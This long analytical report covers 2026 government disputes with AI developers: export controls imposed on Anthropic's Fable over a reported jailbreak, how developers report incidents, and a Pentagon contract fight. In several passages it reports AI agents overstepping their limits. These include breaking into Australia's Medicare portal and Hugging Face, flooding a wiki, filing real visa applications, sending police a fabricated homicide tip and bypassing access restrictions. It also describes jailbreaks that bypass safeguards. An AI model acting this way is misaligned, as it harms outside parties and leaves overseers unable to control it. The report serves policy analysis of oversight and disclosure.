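The officials' version appears mainly in Fox Business and in Axios' *They screwed us*, whose title quotes an official. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) adds Anthropic's claim about how quickly Amodei came to the phone.

| Point in dispute | Officials and people who know their thinking | Anthropic and people close to it |
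|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew that this would be the first test of the June 2 executive order and failed to "honor" it | The government knew the date and did not object, or explicitly approved |
| Start of Friday's talks | Early in the day, lasting for hours | A call at 1 p.m. |
| Explanation given | Officials raised a serious problem and Anthropic brushed it off | Officials mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details |
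| Amodei's whereabouts | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached | There was no retreat |
| Speed of response | Too slow and not serious enough | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes, and Amodei was on the phone within 75 |
| Willingness to act | The company's first position was that it would do nothing | It never refused to fix the problem |

In the table, 15 minutes is how long someone senior at Anthropic took to reply, and 75 minutes is how long the White House took to reach Amodei. Neither figure includes the time Anthropic needed to agree to what officials wanted, and it did not take the models down until it had the letter.

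If both response times are counted from the 1 p.m. call, an executive would have been in touch by 1:15 and Amodei on the phone by 2:15, with the deadline at 2:30. Anthropic could fairly call that quick, while an official could fairly remember that the chief executive was missing for most of the time available. But the letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline, so the delay in reaching Amodei did not by itself prevent a conversation. He may still have joined too late to affect the decision, because Axios' source at the company said he spoke with officials after they had told Anthropic that the export rules were coming.

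The different starting times may also be compatible, because officials could have spent the morning with more junior staff and set a deadline only at 1 p.m., though no account establishes this. Officials may have given no details, and Anthropic may still have had a good idea what they meant, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak.

The last disagreement depends partly on wording. According to Kahn, Politico reported that Amodei turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Bessent told him this was "a bad decision." Declining to withdraw a model is different from declining to repair it. Anthropic could have been willing to start a repair that afternoon, while officials wanted the model withdrawn until the repair was ready.

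According to the official, Anthropic itself gave a wellness retreat as the reason for Amodei's absence. The official has not named the employee who said this, and the person denying it is also anonymous, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company said it. The story was damaging whether or not it was true, because it shifted attention from a dispute about software to whether the chief executive could be bothered to come to the phone.

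The claim that Anthropic ignored the executive order is weak. Early access was voluntary, and even if Anthropic had handed over Fable on the day Trump signed the order, officials would have had it for only seven days before the release. Anthropic says the US and British governments and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. But people on Anthropic's side described the US government both as approving and as not objecting, and a lack of objection is not necessarily approval.

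### What Tom Brown and Sarah Heck did

Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of computing capacity, spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross over the first weekend. He later sat with government specialists and went line by line through how the models behave under stress, according to a source cited by Axios. Someone in his position can hear an NSA engineer's objection, say whether a fix is possible and commit the company to it in the same meeting.

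Sarah Heck, the policy chief, became more involved as the talks grew more technical. Kahn reports that Anthropic chose her and Brown to lead the negotiations with the White House. He writes that Heck served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, while Axios had reported that she served there under Obama, and she may have served under both. Her government experience would have helped with a different problem from Brown's, because several agency heads had to approve the repairs before the models could return.

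By Sunday, June 14, Anthropic had sent three specialists who did much of the early technical work: Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Logan Graham, who evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. Commerce planned to meet them on Monday, and Anthropic had also scheduled meetings with the CIA and Kratsios.

Accounts differ on whether Brown took Amodei's place. Kahn writes that after the first calls Amodei let others take the lead, because Anthropic hoped to make the conflict less personal. Axios' source denied that Amodei ever stepped aside and someone else replaced him. Amodei reportedly spent that weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed, and the following Wednesday he was in the same room as Trump at the G7 summit in France. He clearly remained involved, though he may have stayed in charge of the company's position while Brown and Heck handled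 the daily talks.

Lutnick addressed the letter ending the controls to Brown, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Eighteen days earlier, Lutnick had called Amodei. This suggests that by the end of June, Brown was the person Commerce dealt with, whatever his formal role.

### Was poor communication to blame?

One person who knew the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Another said that since it may be impossible to prevent every jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." A US official said Anthropic eventually understood that it had to be on the same side as the government.

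Anthropic's public response on Friday night can't have helped. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the government's action a "misunderstanding," described the vulnerabilities as minor and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic made them publicly when officials already felt ignored. The June 12 statement also didn't mention that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic acknowledged on June 30.

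Bad communication may explain why officials sent the letter on Friday instead of talking through the weekend, but it doesn't explain why the controls lasted until June 30. From Saturday onward, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder were on the phone to officials, its best specialists were in Washington, and the two sides met online every day, according to a Fox Business source. Sacks wrote over the weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved," but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

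### Did they disagree about the danger?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration as Fable.

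More than 100 independent security experts agreed in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other available models had the same abilities and that defenders need AI to scan code for vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research and that Fable had done what defenders need models to do. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules and that officials should focus on making computer systems harder to attack.

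The government's best reply is that Mythos was behind Fable's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. A larger gap in a weak model's safeguards would still expose only a weak model, but one in Fable's could expose Mythos. An official can therefore accept that the first jailbreak was harmless and still want the model offline until engineers understand how it happened. Fox Business, relying on officials, described the workaround as opening Mythos's full hacking abilities, which would be far more serious than anything Anthropic or the outside experts described.

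Anthropic and the experts have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether this jailbreak gave attackers a new ability, because anyone with Amazon's report and an older model can repeat the comparison. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it hasn't published them. It is harder to know whether a worse jailbreak was likely to follow. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, which is reassuring but no guarantee, since the model had been on sale for only a few days.

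The talks suggest that officials really were worried about the safeguards. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first repairs, and agency heads approved the later ones gradually. If officials had only wanted Anthropic to be humble, they could have accepted the first repairs along with an apology. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That seems to conflict with the rejection, but testers can think safeguards are very strong in general and still want a particular gap closed.

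### How much did earlier hostility matter?

The administration had distrusted Anthropic long before Fable. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April. Kahn also lists Anthropic decisions that annoyed Trump's circle, such as hiring Biden's AI officials and, in March 2025, pulling its legal work from two firms that had settled with Trump.

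Officials were already concerned about foreign access to Mythos and considering export controls before Jassy called with Amazon's warning. About two weeks before the shutdown, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls because of a foreign organization on its Mythos access list, according to Axios. The company's side says it removed the organization without any such threat.

According to one person familiar with the matter, cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the government imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026). The form of the order fits this suspicion. Amazon found its jailbreak in Fable, but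 Commerce also restricted Mythos, which only trusted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. An order aimed at foreign users is an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily. On June 26, the government relaxed the controls first for Mythos, the more dangerous version, and only for organizations in the United States. Officials apparently cared a great deal about who had the model, as well as how well its safeguards worked.

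Some evidence suggests that hostility was not the main cause. Bessent and Wiles had worked to repair relations with Anthropic that spring, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated." One of the angriest officials said that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now regretted it. People who had wanted to destroy the company would not have felt let down. The government also delayed GPT-5.6, even though it liked OpenAI. But OpenAI received a request before it released its model widely, while Anthropic received an order after hundreds of millions of people had gained access to Fable.

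Politics also affected how officials heard the technical arguments. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, mocked Anthropic's choice of Moussouris because her profile on X listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. Chris Krebs, a cybersecurity official whom Trump fired in 2020 for contradicting his claims about election fraud, then vouched for her. None of this has any bearing on what Amazon's report contained, but Anthropic needed to persuade particular officials and had picked a witness they were inclined to ignore.

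The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the episode. Distrust made officials quick to use the strongest measure they had, and because Friday afternoon's phone calls went badly, nobody inside the government was willing to argue for waiting. The models then stayed offline because of the disagreement about the safeguards, until Anthropic changed them. The evidence for this reading is weakest for Friday, because the officials on those calls have spoken only anonymously.

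### Could the government legally do this?

Commerce did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. It had never used one as broadly as the letter to Anthropic, which covered every foreign national in the world and applied to models that had not been under export controls before.

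Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." Customers send Fable questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model itself stays on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Bullock said Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible systems like this. The order might also violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

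The government's position was also politically inconsistent. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that Anthropic needed a license to offer its best models to most of the world ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic had long said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

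The order's legal weakness made little difference to the negotiations. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic had to comply before contesting it. A lawsuit would also have taken time, while customers waited and a share sale approached. A company in that position will usually prefer to negotiate, even if it expects to win in court.

### How the controls ended

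On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export either model. He said publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

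The company also made promises about its future conduct:

- Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff working alongside the testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the right officials and let the government test the new safeguards.
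- It will set up teams for joint research on security and give the government computing power for it.
- It will work with other developers and the government on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was a continuation of work Anthropic was already doing with the government. It is unclear whether these promises were conditions for lifting the controls or whether Anthropic offered them to improve relations. Either way, Anthropic agreed to more than fixing the jailbreak would have required, while the government made no public promise about when it would use such an order again. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar actions could recur and could harm its reputation "regardless of the ultimate outcome," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

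Anthropic also started to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
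4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain if older models could do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicated, and high if it unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, as officials told Fox Business. The two sides could settle this factual disagreement by giving an older model the same tasks. With a scale, they would at least have known to run that test early on Friday.

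### What an emergency contact needs

A developer needs someone officials can reach at any time. In June, Anthropic promised a team that would monitor jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. That would help with a report from a security researcher, but Amazon's warning went from its chief executive to a cabinet secretary. The team would also need a phone number that Treasury, Commerce and the White House have, and someone on duty who can get the chief executive out of a meeting.

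The contact also needs authority to restrict a model. Amodei had it, but his only options on Friday seem to have been to leave Fable up or take it down. A contact with options in between could have offered to send every security-related request to Opus 4.8 for the weekend. Programmers would have complained, but people using Fable to write letters or analyze spreadsheets would not have noticed. Officials might have refused the offer, but it would have been much harder to say that Anthropic was doing nothing.

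This authority should not become a duty to obey every call. If a company had to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users whenever it received an unexplained demand, a single mistaken warning from another company could shut down any model in the country. Officials would have to send their evidence, and the contact would need enough technical knowledge to judge it, or an engineer on duty who could. Anthropic said on Friday night that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which is very little to base such a decision on.

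Finally, both sides need to agree beforehand on how to measure severity and what happens at each level. Anthropic's proposal does this only in part. It promised to begin deploying protections immediately only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic judged Amazon's finding to be far below that level, so it could have followed its new policy and still refused Bessent's request. The scale would prevent a repeat only if the government accepted it and both sides had agreed what to do while a score was in dispute.

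How much each of these would have helped depends on what went wrong in June.

| What the contact needs | If communication was the problem | If the danger was in dispute | If earlier hostility was the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reachability | Some help, mainly if officials are right about the delays | Almost none | Almost none |
| Authority to restrict the model | Probably enough to prevent the order | Could have bought time for tests | Might have delayed the order |
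| Technical knowledge | Some help, by showing that Anthropic took the warning seriously | A lot of help, if officials shared the evidence | Little help, since officials distrusted the source |
| An agreed severity scale | Some help, by giving both sides the same terms | The most help | Some help, by making unequal treatment easier to see |

Authority to restrict the model and an agreed severity scale could each have helped under any of the three explanations. No agreed scale existed in June, so of the two, Anthropic had only the authority that Friday. Authority is the most burdensome of the four for a company to use, because each temporary restriction disappoints customers and may encourage officials to ask again. Reachability is much less burdensome, but if Anthropic's figures are right, the company already had most of it on June 12.

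## Telling the government when something goes wrong

In June 2026 Amazon told officials about a weakness in Anthropic's Fable. More often that year, developers were the first to know that their models had done something wrong, usually during training or testing, and had to decide when to tell the government.

Officials have a practical reason to care about that decision, because they can't fix a security flaw they don't know about. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. A criminal could have found the same flaw, but the agency that runs the portal didn't hear about it for twelve weeks.

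Companies also have a political reason to tell the government about a breach. If officials first learn of it from a reporter, they will wonder what else the company hasn't told them and trust its word less next time.

### When it happened, when the company knew and when officials heard

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
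| Anthropic model files US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | By July 23 | It notified the EU, date unclear; unclear for US agencies |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before September 4 | Unclear |

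How quickly a company discovers a problem depends on how closely it watches its models. The company then chooses how long to wait before telling the government, and most of the complaints are about that delay.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because in November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these messages. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then moved on to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching billions of past runs.

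OpenAI told the agency, Services Australia, 29 days later. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though a phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have shortened it. The messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

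Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it himself at the United Nations. On September 28, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it "should have handled" its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney the next week. But Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that Altman was absent.

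The apology seems to have helped. Albanese said OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). But the breach led to a government task force and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government wants to introduce in 2027.

### Anthropic's models on government websites

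Anthropic's two cases were less serious, but they did more damage to its standing in Washington. In the first, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

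In the second, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

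A false homicide tip from Anthropic's AI to the Philadelphia police website went to a spam folder. If it had reached a detective, someone might have spent part of the summer looking for a witness who didn't exist. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to September 28, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

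Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on Thursday, October 8, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) the next day. The report also describes models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic wrote that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring could catch such behavior.

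### Was Anthropic "hiding the ball"?

Amodei signed the safety accord at the White House gathering on September 29, after the discovery but before the notice. "They were hiding the ball," an official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete.

If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip only the day before the gathering. The only date available for its discovery of the visa applications is "late September," so it may have found them before or after September 29. None of the accounts shows that Amodei knew about either when he met with the president. Anthropic reported the incidents itself, when apparently nobody outside the company had noticed them, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide them.

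The complaint that Anthropic was slow has more support. It took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police and at least eight to tell the State Department. Anthropic could have written to both on the first day, before finishing a review, to say that a model had submitted a form by mistake and that more might turn up. The White House also had very little time to prepare before the report came out. In a statement published on Friday, the Super Intelligence Force said that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today." The task force may therefore have heard even later than the State Department, unless it wrote the statement on Thursday.

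*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed that statement in full. The statement called the models' actions "unauthorized and fraudulent" and demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public." Anthropic did not name the organizations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It could hardly satisfy both the task force and the agencies.

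### When officials read about it first

Anthropic told the agencies before it told the public. OpenAI was less forthcoming in the German case, in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

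The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports OpenAI's explanation that it handled the Hugging Face incident as a traditional security incident, but treated the wiki incident as an example of misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend), similar to others it had already described. The distinction would make little difference to whoever runs the wiki, but security teams have well-established procedures for telling victims, while alignment researchers are more used to writing papers.

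*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. It isn't clear whether Google had told any government by then.

Even when a company announces an incident, outsiders may not be able to tell what officials know. The National (2026) asked the FBI in July whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The FBI declined to comment, and the National Cyber Director's office had not answered before publication.

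Members of Congress have started to ask the companies directly. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to ask Anthropic how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized environment, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body. After Anthropic replied on August 24, he wrote again to request the company's internal rules for when it must report an incident to its leadership, the people affected and the government.

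### Early notice or accurate notice

Companies have good reasons to wait before reporting a problem. A first report is often wrong about how much happened. If Anthropic had called the State Department about one stray visa application, it might have had to call back several times as it found the other 19. A company preparing to sell shares, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were, also has to worry that a mistaken early statement will turn up in a lawsuit. Officials can also overreact. On June 12 they acted on a jailbreak report within a day or so, before the two sides had agreed on how serious it was. If companies pass on every oddity they find in billions of test runs, agencies will stop reading the reports.

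Still, the owner of a vulnerable system can repair it without knowing why a model attacked it. Services Australia could have started repairs on August 12 if OpenAI had sent it one sentence about where the flaw was. OpenAI also couldn't be sure that nobody else had found the flaw. According to Fischer and Presta, the company has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

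A company can first send a short warning marked as preliminary and give a full account later. The warning should go first to whoever can fix the problem, and the public announcement should wait until the fix is in place. The visa applications were less urgent, since the State Department had not processed them and there was no flaw to repair. Waiting eight days probably harmed nobody there, but it lost Anthropic trust at the White House that a brief call on the first day might have kept.

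Early reporting only works if companies don't suffer for it. Anthropic voluntarily reported its incidents, and the task force responded by publicly accusing its models of fraud. The next company to find a minor but embarrassing incident in its logs may prolong its review to delay reporting it.

### What the law requires

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test environment. The main anti-hacking statute is little help, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. When an agent gains such access unprompted, it is hard to identify a person who intended it.

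California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is therefore the main American reporting law for now. It gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law as enacted in 2025 covers four kinds of incident:

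- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

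California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but they don't take effect until the start of 2027 and use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

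The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay." The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed the chapter that contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

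OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The break-in caused no death, injury or serious damage to property, so it may not fit the Act's definition of a reportable incident. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

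### The federal process

The task force's October statement was supposed to fill the gap in the United States. It said every AI company must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional." But it didn't define an incident, cite a legal basis for the duty or name a penalty for ignoring it. It mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, presumably the accord of September 29, which has no legal force. A company might comply anyway, because the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline four months earlier.

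At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of designing the process. Anthropic may therefore end up reporting its failures to the department that declared it a supply-chain risk.

NIST, NSA and CISA soon supplied the missing definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The document also includes a category for near-misses. Its ten recommended practices include notifying the government, telling the affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company.

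This definition is much broader than California's. It would cover the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face incident, and very probably the German wiki, whether OpenAI called it misalignment or a security incident. Some cases, such as the Philadelphia tip, would still be arguable. Anthropic had told Claude to perform tasks on random web pages and hadn't forbidden it to submit forms, so a lawyer could say the tip wasn't entirely "uninstructed." The definition also leaves out actions that an agent takes on an attacker's instructions, so Amazon's jailbreak of Fable would not normally count as a control incident.

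The practices are voluntary, and "significant" remains vague because the agencies left a system for scoring severity to future work. In May, slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), defined incident reporting as formal notice to a "designated government body," but in October a company still had to work out which body that was. Companies told Curi that the administration's process was not straightforward and that they wanted more clarity.

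By mid-November the task force was trying a gentler approach, urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, an AI vendor. That would address the fear of punishment, but federal agencies' promise would not by itself bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

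### How nuclear plants and banks do it

Under long-standing rules, a nuclear power plant that declares an emergency must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. It calls an operations center that has someone on duty day and night, and if the center asks, the plant must keep the line open. Less urgent events have limits of four or eight hours, and for many of them a written report follows within 60 days. One of the four-hour rules applies when a plant plans a news release about an event that concerns public health and safety, so the regulator should not have to learn of it from the news. (The commission has been rewriting its rules since 2025, so some of these details may change.)

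A bank must tell its federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has happened. The rule covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations, or are reasonably likely to. An email or telephone call is enough. The rule prescribes no form or detailed contents because regulators wanted an early alert. A company that provides services to a bank must notify a contact the bank has chosen in advance if a problem disrupts those services for four hours or more. For critical infrastructure generally, a federal rule proposed under a 2022 law would require reports within 72 hours of an incident and 24 hours of a ransom payment, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

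Both industries ask for very little information in the first notice, so it can be both early and accurate. They also decide in advance whom to contact, which would have kept OpenAI's email from going to a public tip inbox.

AI incidents can be harder for victims to notice. A bank usually notices when its payment system stops working, and a plant operator can read the instruments, but Services Australia noticed nothing because the agent took some data and left the portal running. Requiring victims to report doesn't help when only the developer knows there is a victim, so AI developers need their own duty to report to the government. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one with a limit of 24 hours from discovery. Before releasing a model, a developer would write down why it does not threaten national security, and anything that later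 weakened one of those claims would count as an incident.

### The Medicare breach under each rule

The table treats each of these rules as if it had applied to OpenAI in August. It counts from the end of August 12, the latest OpenAI could have learned of the breach, because its security team had recorded it by then.

| Rule | Time allowed | Notice due by | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
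| Nuclear plants, declared emergency | 1 hour | August 13, 1 a.m. | No, nobody was in physical danger |
| Super Intelligence Force | "Immediately" | August 12 | Probably, but the demand dates from October |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | August 13 | No |
| The 2025 proposal | 24 hours | August 13 | Only if OpenAI had made a claim that the breach weakened |
| US banks | 36 hours | August 14 | Probably not, since the portal kept working |
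| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | August 15 | Almost certainly not |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | August 17 | Doubtful, since it happened outside the EU and involved an unreleased model |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | August 27 | Almost certainly not |
| What OpenAI did | 29 days | September 10 | |

OpenAI probably broke none of these reporting rules, because those in force at the time almost certainly didn't cover the breach. If all the rules had applied, it would have missed every deadline, the longest by two weeks. Services Australia would have heard two weeks sooner if California had kept its 15-day deadline but defined reportable incidents more broadly. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours, the limit in New York and Illinois, would not have helped the agency.

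All the fixed deadlines also start only when a company discovers or confirms an incident. OpenAI's agent entered the portal on June 19, 83 days before the email. The first 54 of those days had passed by August 12, and no deadline in the table would have shortened that period. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine to report it. A company that rarely checks its logs will discover fewer incidents, and so have fewer to report, than one that checks every night.

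## When a company refuses the government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

OpenAI and Anthropic irritated officials by reporting incidents late, but neither disputed that the government should hear about them. In February 2026 Anthropic openly refused something the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and by the end of September two federal courts had disagreed about whether this was lawful.

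The relationship had been good until then. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with the company. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

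### "All lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." On January 9 Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

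Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, politely exchanged draft contract language by email from December. On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, met Hegseth. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

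Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

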